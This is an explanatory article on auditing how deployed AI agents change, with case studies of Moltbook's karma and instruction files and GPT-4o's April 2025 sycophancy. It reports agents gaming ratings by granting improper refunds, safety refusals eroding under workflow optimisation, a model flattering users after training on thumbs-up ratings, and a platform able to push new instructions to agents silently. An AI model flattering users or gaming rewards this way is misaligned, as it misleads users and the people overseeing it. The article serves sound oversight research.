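# Auditing behaviour change in autonomous AI agents: reward disclosure, drift audits and reputation standards

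## What changes in an AI agent, and the three measures proposed

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching, posting, calling other software or making payments, with little human direction of each step. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, and the software around it carries the step out and returns the result to the model. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. Agents also work on hosting platforms, which are services run by other firms, such as marketplaces, social networks and exchanges. The deployer is the firm or person who puts an agent to use, and the developer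 is the one that trained the model.

An agent's behaviour can change after release. The developer may retrain the model, the deployer may rewrite the instructions, the agent's memory may fill up, or the platform may change what it rewards. People outside those companies usually see only the result. Proposals to give them more information amount to three measures: disclosing the rewards that act on agents, requiring that changes in behaviour be auditable, and setting standards for the reputation systems people use to decide which agents to trust.

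In an invented example, a shop sells kitchen appliances on an online marketplace and uses an agent to handle complaints. Shop policy allows refunds for faulty goods returned within 30 days and sends all other requests to staff. After each conversation the customer gives the agent one to five stars. The marketplace shows the average beside the shop's name and uses it to rank search results. In January the agent grants 2% of requests that fall outside the policy. By June it grants 20% of them and its rating has gone up, though nobody at the shop decided on the change.

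### The parts that can change

Five things could lie behind the extra refunds: the model's weights, its instructions, its memory, its tools, or the platform around it.

Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds to any input. A shop that rents a model over the internet sends its requests to a fixed address. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that the provider can change the weights, the safety rules or the serving software while the address stays the same. In their small trial, a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but with three to five runs per prompt, it could also have been chance. They acknowledge that the two are difficult to tell apart when providers rarely disclose versions or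 detailed updates.

An agent's behaviour can change without any change to the model's weights when someone edits its instructions (the standing text it receives before each conversation) or settings such as how long it may reason. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which later testing linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. A record of changes does not seem to be enough to explain behaviour. Anthropic could date all three changes to the day, but users noticed the problem first, the company's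 own tests did not initially reproduce it, and confirming the cause of the bug took over a week.

Deployers can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and varied one layer of their setup at a time. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words when they changed the personality file, and from 92 to 216 when they changed the model. The researchers wrote the personalities to be as different as possible (one told the agent to speak rarely), so the results show how far an operator can push an agent but give little evidence of what a typical edit would do.

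An agent's memory consists of notes that it stores from earlier work and rereads later. Memory can change without anyone editing it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually distorts the stored notes. Accurate notes can also cause problems. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored preferences, such as cost-consciousness, and then gave them tasks to which those preferences were irrelevant. The preferences still degraded the values the models passed to their tools, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The team refined its 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so these rates apply to a stress test, not to ordinary use.

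An agent's tools are the outside programs it can call, and its workflow is the order in which its steps run. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to improve a coding agent's workflow. The search selected a seemingly harmless design that made three attempts at each task and combined them. With this design, the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer.

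The platform is outside the agent but controls much of what reaches it, including listings, messages, ratings, rankings and access. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a language model checked the listing policies of 15 platforms for goods, jobs and rentals, and two authors spot-checked the results. None of the policies protected AI agents against text written to manipulate them.

| What changes | Who can change it | Where a trace may remain |
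|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Developer's training and release records; deployers may see no new version name |
| Instructions and settings | Deployer, or the developer of a finished product | Edit history of whoever made the change |
| Memory | The agent's own operation, on storage the deployer or its supplier runs | Stored notes, unless newer ones overwrite them |
| Tools and workflow | Deployer and outside suppliers | Software versions and logs of calls |
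| Platform | Hosting platform | Published rules; internal records of ranking and ratings |

### A division of control

For each row of that table, no single party has all the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about the supply chain in general, and adds that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The kitchen shop, for example, can read its own instructions and perhaps its agent's notes, but it cannot inspect the weights or the marketplace's ranking formula.

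Changes can therefore go unnoticed when one company supplies the model and another deploys it. According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), the deployer's ordinary change control would miss a provider's new model version because it is not a change event at the deployer's firm. Yet the new version makes the firm's earlier measurements of normal behaviour useless. The paper proposes suspending the agent until new measurements exist. The law has a similar gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems' risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that companies' roles are clear.

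Published information does little to fill the gap. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

### Rewards in training and incentives in use

"Reward" refers to two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. In training, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The change applies to every copy of the model and remains after the scoring stops.

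A star rating on a marketplace does not itself change an agent's weights. It can influence what the agent does next only through text in the current conversation, a note in memory, or a person who reads the ratings and edits the instructions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes both mechanisms, changing the weights and changing what the model is given, with one formula, Π′ = f(Π, τ, r). Here Π is the agent with all its parts, τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and f is the rule that produces the updated agent Π′. The result depends on which parts f is allowed to change. If f rewrites only the memory, the agent may behave differently even though the model is the same. A developer may also combine the two mechanisms by collecting ratings from use and training the next model on them.

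Shao and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the refund agent. They ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then abruptly became unsafe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a separate test with 40 hand-written cases and seven models, Shao and colleagues found no unsafe behaviour when they removed the memory, so the incentive worked through the stored experience. Telling the models to treat memories only as reference cut the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. These results all come from simulations with models from 2025 or earlier, and the change at round 60 comes from a single run. They show that the mechanism exists, but not how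 common it is.

If the incentive worked through the agent's memory, the shop should be able to end the extra refunds by deleting the agent's notes, but this would change nothing if the developer had trained a new model on customers' star ratings.

### Updates, drift and changed surroundings

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time, measured against a baseline. The baseline is the recorded behaviour of a named version on a fixed set of tests or a fixed sample of real use. Chishti and colleagues use the word only for unintended changes. The wider definition suits outsiders better, because they can measure a change but can rarely tell whether anyone intended it. When a shop's agent becomes more generous with refunds, for example, the change is an intended update if the shop wrote it into the instructions, and unintended drift if it arose from the agent's notes.

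Sometimes an agent's surroundings change while the agent stays the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters and gave away a games console. Similarly, the refund agent might respond to a given message just as it did in January, but customers may have learned which messages work.

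*RADE* (2026) defines a statistic that helps to separate these possibilities. Drift between two versions is D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)], the share of requests x for which version 1 and version 2 choose different outcomes, such as granting a refund or passing the case to staff. Suppose the shop has kept 1,000 old requests, of which 300 fall outside its policy. The January agent grants 6 of those 300, and the June agent grants the same 6 and 54 more. If the two agents choose the same outcome for every other request, D is 54/1,000, or 0.054. If D were near zero while live refunds rose, the customers or the marketplace would be the more likely cause.

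Language models vary from run to run, so the shop should first compare the January agent with itself to learn how much difference chance produces. The June copy must also include the June memory, because Shao and colleagues' evidence suggests that a copy without it might pass perfectly. D also doesn't measure the content of a decision, so a refund that changes from $40 to $400 counts as no change if both outcomes are "grant". As *RADE* notes, a high D doesn't mean that the agent got worse, since some updates are improvements.

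### What each measure would reveal

Disclosure of reward structures would require developers, deployers and platforms to state which reward signals act on an agent, where each comes from and how much weight it has. A reward signal is any measurement used to make some behaviour more likely, such as a training score or a marketplace star rating. Disclosure is meant to let outsiders see which behaviour is being encouraged before harm appears. For the refund agent, it would show that customers' star ratings affect the shop's ranking and that no signal measures the cost of improper refunds. That would justify a closer look at the agent, but it would not show that the agent had changed, since another agent under the same rating system might follow the refund policy for years.

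Requirements for auditable drift would oblige companies to keep enough records and repeatable tests for an outsider to detect a change, date it and trace it to a cause. An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria, and this evidence would help an auditor decide whether a change was material, meaning large enough to trigger a duty such as retesting or notice. In the example, an auditor with saved copies of the memory could find the week when improper refunds began to climb and the note that preceded the rise. The auditor would still need the shop's policy to establish that the refunds were improper. An agent that had overpaid since its first day would show no drift, because its behaviour would not have changed.

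Standards for reputation systems would set common rules for who may rate an agent, what the record contains and which identity it is attached to. They would let a customer, a business or another agent judge an unfamiliar agent by its past conduct. This only works if the agent keeps the same identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that where an agent can easily switch identities, damage to its reputation need not last, and reputation may fail to discipline its behaviour.

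The refund agent exposes a different weakness. Its reputation is excellent because the people it overpays are the ones who rate it, while the shop that bears the cost cannot. A standard that made identities permanent and ratings impossible to forge would not fix this, because the agent's five-star ratings are genuine. The next shop thinking of using the agent could see the problem only if the agent's record included compliance with the deployer's policy.

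### Whether platforms should have new duties

The case for new duties on platforms begins with the information only they have. A marketplace writes the rating rules, ranks the sellers and can compare the agents of thousands of shops, while each shop sees only its own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would require platforms to disclose what access they give agents, what they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Users who cannot see that a platform is hindering their agent have no reason to switch. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, records complaints that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

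The same report contains most of the objections. Participants described monitoring as costly and drift as hard to detect, and they saw a need for baselines and for thresholds at which a deviation should prompt action. A legal duty could take effect before anyone is able to comply with it. Logs may expose personal data. Rao and colleagues also record worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to optimise for it, and publishing a ranking formula encourages them to do so. Platforms might even welcome some duties for the wrong reasons, since a vague duty to police agents would give a marketplace an excuse to exclude a competitor's. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines platforms' power to exclude users' agents arbitrarily, and treats certification as a rule that could limit that power, because platforms would have to admit an agent that met the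 standard.

These objections are strongest against holding platforms responsible for how agents behave, since a platform cannot see the weights, instructions or memory that produced the behaviour. They are much weaker against requiring platforms to explain how ratings affect ranking and to keep dated records of ratings and transactions, most of which a marketplace already holds. Disclosing the sensitive parts only to an auditor would address some of the concern about privacy and gaming. In the refund case, the marketplace could then supply the date and rating of every conversation, but the shop would still have to supply the notes through which those ratings led to refunds.

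## Moltbook: a platform's points, its instructions and its agents' behaviour

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents write the posts and people are supposed only to watch. It opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, and his agent wrote the code, according to Fortune (2026). The platform acts on its agents by giving them points and sending them written instructions, both of which outsiders can partly observe. Two large studies from 2026 look for effects, one mainly of the points and the other mainly of the instructions, and they disagree considerably.

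### Karma and the heartbeat file

Agents on Moltbook post and comment in topic communities, or "submolts", and can vote each other's contributions up or down. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. An agent's karma is the running total of approval for everything it has written. Karma does not change the model's weights, so it can affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent or its owner reads it.

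The instructions reach agents more directly. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an AI assistant running on its owner's computer and wakes it at intervals to work through a checklist. OpenClaw calls this wake-up the heartbeat. To join Moltbook, an owner sends the agent a link to a file, skill.md, which explains how to register and post. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quoted that file's instruction to download another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it whenever four hours had passed since the agent's last visit. On 5 February Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes. By editing one file, the platform can therefore give all its active agents new instructions within half an hour, possibly without their owners' knowledge. Willison warned in January that safety depended on the site's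 owner not abusing this arrangement and on nobody breaking into the site.

Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Days later every agent's access key stopped working. To get a new one, owners had to pass a human verification check and accept new terms, according to an X post quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026). The terms set a minimum age of 13 and make users fully responsible for their agents' actions. DigitalToday reports that the old terms had made the AI responsible for agents' posts, and that owners still sign up through an X account. None of these changes concerns karma or gives outsiders access to old versions of the instruction files.

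### Upvotes and stated personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments from Moltbook's first month. They asked, among other things, whether popularity draws agents away from their stated persona, the short description an agent gives of itself. They kept the 9,214 agents that had a description of at least 50 characters, three or more posts, and a top post with a positive score.

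Their measure relies on a small language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. For each agent, Feng and colleagues found the post with the most upvotes, then averaged the persona's similarity to all earlier posts and, separately, to all later posts. The later average was lower for 6,538 agents, or 71.0%, and the mean fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The paper reports, without giving a figure, that agents with higher-scoring top posts were more common among those that drifted, as one would expect if upvotes caused the drift.

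*The Moltbook Files* (2026), a later paper, lists agents shifting their content towards upvoted patterns as a known risk. *MoltNet* doesn't show this shift, because Feng and colleagues measured how far later posts were from the persona, not how close they were to the popular post.

They also had no control group. To attribute the fall in similarity to upvotes, one would need to know how similarity changes around an ordinary post, which could be measured by picking one of each agent's posts at random and repeating the calculation. Similarity might well fall there too. New agents often begin by introducing themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, found that introductions were one of the most common subjects among heavily discussed posts. An introduction naturally resembles a profile, so if an agent starts with one, almost any dividing line would put its most persona-like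 post on the "before" side.

Similarity did fall over time. Among agents active for at least seven days, Feng and colleagues' running average, which doesn't take votes into account, fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This drop of 0.033 is smaller than the drop of 0.089 around the top post, so time may not account for all of the larger drop. But the two figures come from different sets of agents, and the running average includes comments.

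In another check, Feng and colleagues shuffled posts and comments among agents to estimate chance similarity, comparing each text with another agent's persona. The median similarity was 0.4907. Both averages in the drift result are well below that, at 0.345 before an agent's most popular post and 0.256 after it. Even before that post, these agents' posts resembled their own personas less than a random contribution typically resembles a random persona. The comparison isn't perfect, because the drift result uses only posts, while comments outnumber posts by about five to one in the underlying data. Still, it is hard to read the fall as agents abandoning personas they had been following.

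Cryptocurrency posts may explain some of the low scores. Of all the posts in the dataset, 57.2% were commands for minting a token called mbc-20. These commands are snippets of code that don't resemble any agent's persona. Agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's posts. An agent that had its most popular post in the first week and then started minting would count as having drifted, regardless of the votes it received. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing these posts when they describe how they calculated drift.

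Their companion finding, that agents post more after a success, is weaker. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its top post, and treated anything above half as a response to reward. The average share fell from about 60% for agents with the most karma to about 35% for those near the middle of the ranking. On average, then, agents near the middle wrote most of their posts before the success that supposedly motivated them. The share also depends on when the top post happened to fall. If an agent's first post was its top one, all its other posts came afterwards.

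### Six edits to the instructions

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, up to 9 March. They also retrieved 41 old copies of Moltbook's files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md, which sets limits on agents. They compared each copy with the next and found six changes. For each change, they compared activity in the seven days before with activity in the seven days after, or the four days after for the last change.

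| Date (2026) | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with at least one comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.91 to 3.96 (−88%) |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main community, m/general | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day (−83%) |
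| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day (+160%) |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day (−48%) |

These effects are much larger than the one in *MoltNet*, and the mechanism is easier to believe because agents download the file in order to follow it. The sizes of the effects are harder to believe, because the changes came so close together that most of the seven-day windows overlap, and a lot else was happening at the time.

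The first two changes, for instance, fall on either side of a shutdown. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and that owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. The week before the new check-in interval was therefore not a normal week.

The effect of the caps on new agents is less clear than it seems, because different kinds of agents were probably arriving before and after the caps came in. The caps allowed three posts, 20 comments and one new community on the first day. Average first-day posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. If actions are posts plus comments, as elsewhere in the paper, then comments per new agent fell from about 29 to about 0.4, which a limit of 20 can't explain. The minting wave began the day after the caps came in, and the number of new agents rose from 24,478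 in the earlier window to 68,629 in the later one. Many of the later arrivals were probably minting accounts that never commented.

The same wave makes the crypto ban look more effective than it was. *MoltNet* puts the wave's peak at 9 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' data show a surge on 11 and 12 February, both in the week before the ban. Crypto's share of posts in m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Together with the daily counts, those shares imply that non-crypto posts there fell by roughly 79%. Most of the 83% drop in crypto posts therefore reflects a general fall in volume.

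On 25 February Moltbook introduced a new puzzle and loosened its rules on following. Posts rose by 160%, although the puzzle should if anything have discouraged them, and crypto's share of m/general went from 15.1% to 53.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect the looser rules, but the data cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The week after these changes also overlaps with the introduction of a new heartbeat checklist, which the archive did not save until 5 March. The paper dates the checklist to about 1 March but splits the data on the 5th, so agents may already have been following the new instructions on some of the "before" days. The 48% fall in posts also started from a level that had just risen sharply, and the resulting 17,616 posts a day was still more than the 12,176 of the week before 25 February.

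Behaviour on the platform can change without any individual agent drifting. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had gone silent two days before the study ended, so totals from one week to the next cover largely different agents. Showing that an edit changed a particular agent's behaviour would require tracking that agent before and after the edit.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but their examples do not fit neatly into those two categories. The crypto ban was a sentence in skill.md, and they credit the 48% fall to another sentence, which told agents not to post merely because some time had passed. Their narrower observation that agents carry out steps in the checklist and ignore advice in the reference file is more convincing, though the evidence for it is suggestive at best. Moltbook had always encouraged upvoting but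 added it to the checklist only in March, after which the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The code samples may be a better illustration. Every sample post in all 41 copies went to m/general, as did 63.4% of real posts, though the minting accounts contributed heavily to that share.

### Norms, votes and memory

The two studies contradict each other on whether agents enforce norms. Feng and colleagues say they do. When minting posts spread into communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 886 posts discussed this, and 305 of those complained about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no enforcement. Across 6.7 million comments there were only 1,084 downvotes, and the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

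Both sets of counts can be right, because a complaint does not itself penalise the offender. The 305 complaints are also few compared with some 600,000 minting posts. Enforcement would mean that the offender lost visibility, karma or access, and by that definition the evidence favours Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Their findings on votes matter more for the drift result. Upvotes could have changed what agents wrote only if the agents received them, registered them and applied what they learned to later posts. Votes were scarce, with 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments getting no upvotes. They also had almost no relation to a post's length (a correlation of 0.063, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) or to whether it contained a link. Length and links are crude measures of quality, so the paper's conclusion that votes carry no signal is slightly too strong. But agents do seem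 to have treated voting as an afterthought. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of a discussion, unlike on human sites. That would make sense if the checklist prompted agents to comment but not to vote.

It is unclear what karma measures. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43 and treats karma as a robust indicator of trust. A few extreme accounts could explain the gap, because they can dominate this type of correlation. The agent with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 235,000 points and four posts.

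Zerhoudi and colleagues also write that Moltbook agents had no persistent memory across sessions, which would make upvotes unlikely to influence later posts. This description of the software looks wrong. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, explain that OpenClaw agents keep long-term notes in a file called MEMORY.md and in daily logs. By default, the heartbeat also runs in the same session as the owner's conversations, so material from Moltbook can stay in the agent's context. Upvotes could therefore have influenced later posts through memory or context, but none of these studies shows this happening.

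*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for this kind of adaptation. It describes Moltbook agents as having memory, but reports that they ignored community feedback and did not react to those they interacted with. An agent's topics seemed to depend on its model or its initial prompt. These findings are the most direct evidence against Feng and colleagues' interpretation of their result. Upvotes may have caused some of the drift, but introductions and token minting are simpler explanations that nobody has yet ruled out.

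### How much of the activity people directed

Votes can also influence an agent's behaviour through its owner, who may notice a popular post and ask for more like it. Li's study tried to measure how often people were steering agents by analysing when the agents posted. The heartbeat wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person's prompts make those intervals less regular. For each author, Li computed the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts (their standard deviation divided by their average). Of the 9,838 authors with five or more posts, Li classed 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0), 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and the other 29.9% as ambiguous.

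After the February shutdown, agents could not return until their owners reconnected them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the usual share. This fits the idea that people were closely attending to the irregular accounts.

Li's method may still class too many accounts as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts, with typical gaps of under four minutes and often under one, and concluded that these were scripts posting in bursts. Moltbook's edit to the check-in interval, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, is another problem. An agent that posted exactly on time at every check, every four hours for a week and then every half-hour for five days, would have a coefficient of about 1.2 and be classed as human-influenced.

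Other evidence of human direction does not depend on timing. Li reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent each. The two were probably counting different things, since most registered agents were never confirmed by an owner. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* reports that the site claimed 2.8 million agents in March, of which owners had verified just under 200,000. *When Agents Talk* documents spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li traced six viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports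 that people had staged one of the most famous posts, a call for agents to invent a secret language.

For auditing, the exact share of human activity matters less than outsiders' inability to tell it from the agents' own behaviour. Feng and colleagues compared posts with each agent's publicly visible persona, but the file that sets an agent's personality, SOUL.md, sits on the owner's computer. If an owner rewrites SOUL.md after a popular post and leaves the public description unchanged, the similarity between posts and description falls just as it would if the agent had learned from its votes.

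### What a platform change log would contain

Zerhoudi and colleagues could date Moltbook's edits only because the Wayback Machine happened to have copied the files. It had twelve copies of heartbeat.md from a five-week period, about one every three days, and only two of rules.md. If Moltbook had made an edit and reversed it between copies, the copies would not show it. The posts are better preserved. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) holds 78 days of posts from before and after Meta's purchase of Moltbook, and researchers can use it to look for shifts in behaviour after the takeover. To explain a shift, they would still need the instructions agents were following at the time.

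A requirement to publish a change log would cost a platform like Moltbook very little, as it already sends the current files to any agent that asks. The difficulties with the six changes suggest what the log should include:

- The full text of every version of each file, with the time at which the server began sending it. This would have settled when the March checklist took effect.
- A separate entry for each change, even when several go out together, as on 25 February.
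- Whether the platform's software enforces a rule or the file merely asks agents to obey it. New agents averaged 3.57 first-day posts under a cap of three, so enforcement of that cap was apparently loose.
- Changes that never appear in an instruction file, such as how the site ranks posts, calculates karma, filters spam or removes accounts. Li found four accounts responsible for 32.1% of activity, and their share collapsed to 0.5% after the platform intervened.
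- Outages, security breaches and mass resets of access keys, including the one after Meta's purchase.
- Daily counts of posts, comments, new accounts and agents that had downloaded each version.

Spammers would read the log too, so exact filter thresholds should go only to an auditor. The log would not record edits to SOUL.md or a switch to a different model, so anyone investigating a single agent would also need its owner's records.

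Even a complete log gives only dates, which are weak evidence of cause when other things change in the same week. Moltbook's server decides which file each agent receives, so it could send a new version to a random half of agents for a week and compare them with the rest. On 25 February, it could have separated the effect of the puzzle from that of the rules about following other agents by giving four random groups one change, the other, both or neither. To test the claim about upvotes, Moltbook could hide the scores from a random half of agents and their owners, then check whether the other half move further from their personas.

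## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and experiments on reward and memory

On Moltbook, outsiders could not isolate the effect of upvotes on what agents wrote. A developer that adds user ratings to a model's training can more easily isolate their effect, because it can compare the model before and after. OpenAI added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, in April 2025, and withdrew the updated model within days because it had started flattering people. ChatGPT was mostly a chatbot at the time, but developers use the same kind of training for the models inside agents.

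### The April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, including some to memory and data freshness. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

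In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs signal probably contributed but may not have been the only cause.

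A new signal can weaken an old one without anyone altering the old one. Suppose an answer's total score is

R = (1 − w)P + wT

where P is the score from the primary signal, T is the score from the thumbs signal, and w is the weight on the thumbs. In an invented case, a candid answer has P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a flattering answer has P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. With w at 0.3 the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. With w at 0.4 it loses by 0.68 to 0.72, and training starts to favour flattery. The tipping point is one third. OpenAI has not said what its weights were or what the primary signal measured.

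OpenAI tested the update on fixed question sets covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which compared users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the A/B results and released the update, but later said this was the wrong decision.

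The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become a training reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them in a test, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and staff changed its system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from the same week.

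OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to publish its reward signals or their weights.

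### Whether a notice would have helped

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, and it admits that its release notes contained too little about the changes. Mentioning the new thumbs signal in the notes probably would not have warned anyone, because OpenAI's own staff knew the signal, the weights and the test results and still released the model.

A short notice might also have failed to show readers that anything had changed. OpenAI first described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but later described an additional signal introduced in this update. Both descriptions can be true if earlier updates used the ratings differently or gave them less weight. But "we train on user feedback" would have been accurate both before and after the update. To notice the change, a reader would need the signals' old and new weights. Even those would not be enough to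 predict flattery, because the tipping point in the invented case above depends on how each signal scores a flattering answer, and someone has to run the signals on real answers to find that out.

Notice of the new reward would have been much more useful alongside a list of the release tests. Anyone who saw that OpenAI had begun rewarding user approval, and that it had no test for sycophancy, could have asked for one. They would also have needed access to the model before release to find the problem earlier than everybody else. GPT-4o's fault came to light in three days because the people it flattered could see it. An agent that quietly steered shoppers towards worse products could go unnoticed for far longer, so early notice of its reward would be more useful.

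### Training on an audience's choices

OpenAI never published a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot measure what the signal did. Researchers can isolate a reward's effect in an experiment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

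The audience was itself a language model. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, each of whom read two versions of a message, wrote down some thoughts about them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member wrote. The two quantities that training minimises are

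L(rejection) = −E[log π(m* | a)]

L(text feedback) = L(rejection) − λ E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, a is the source item, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, m* is the winner and tᵢ is what audience member i wrote. E is the average over the training examples, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight of the second task. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, and the only safeguard against false claims was an instruction to stay truthful.

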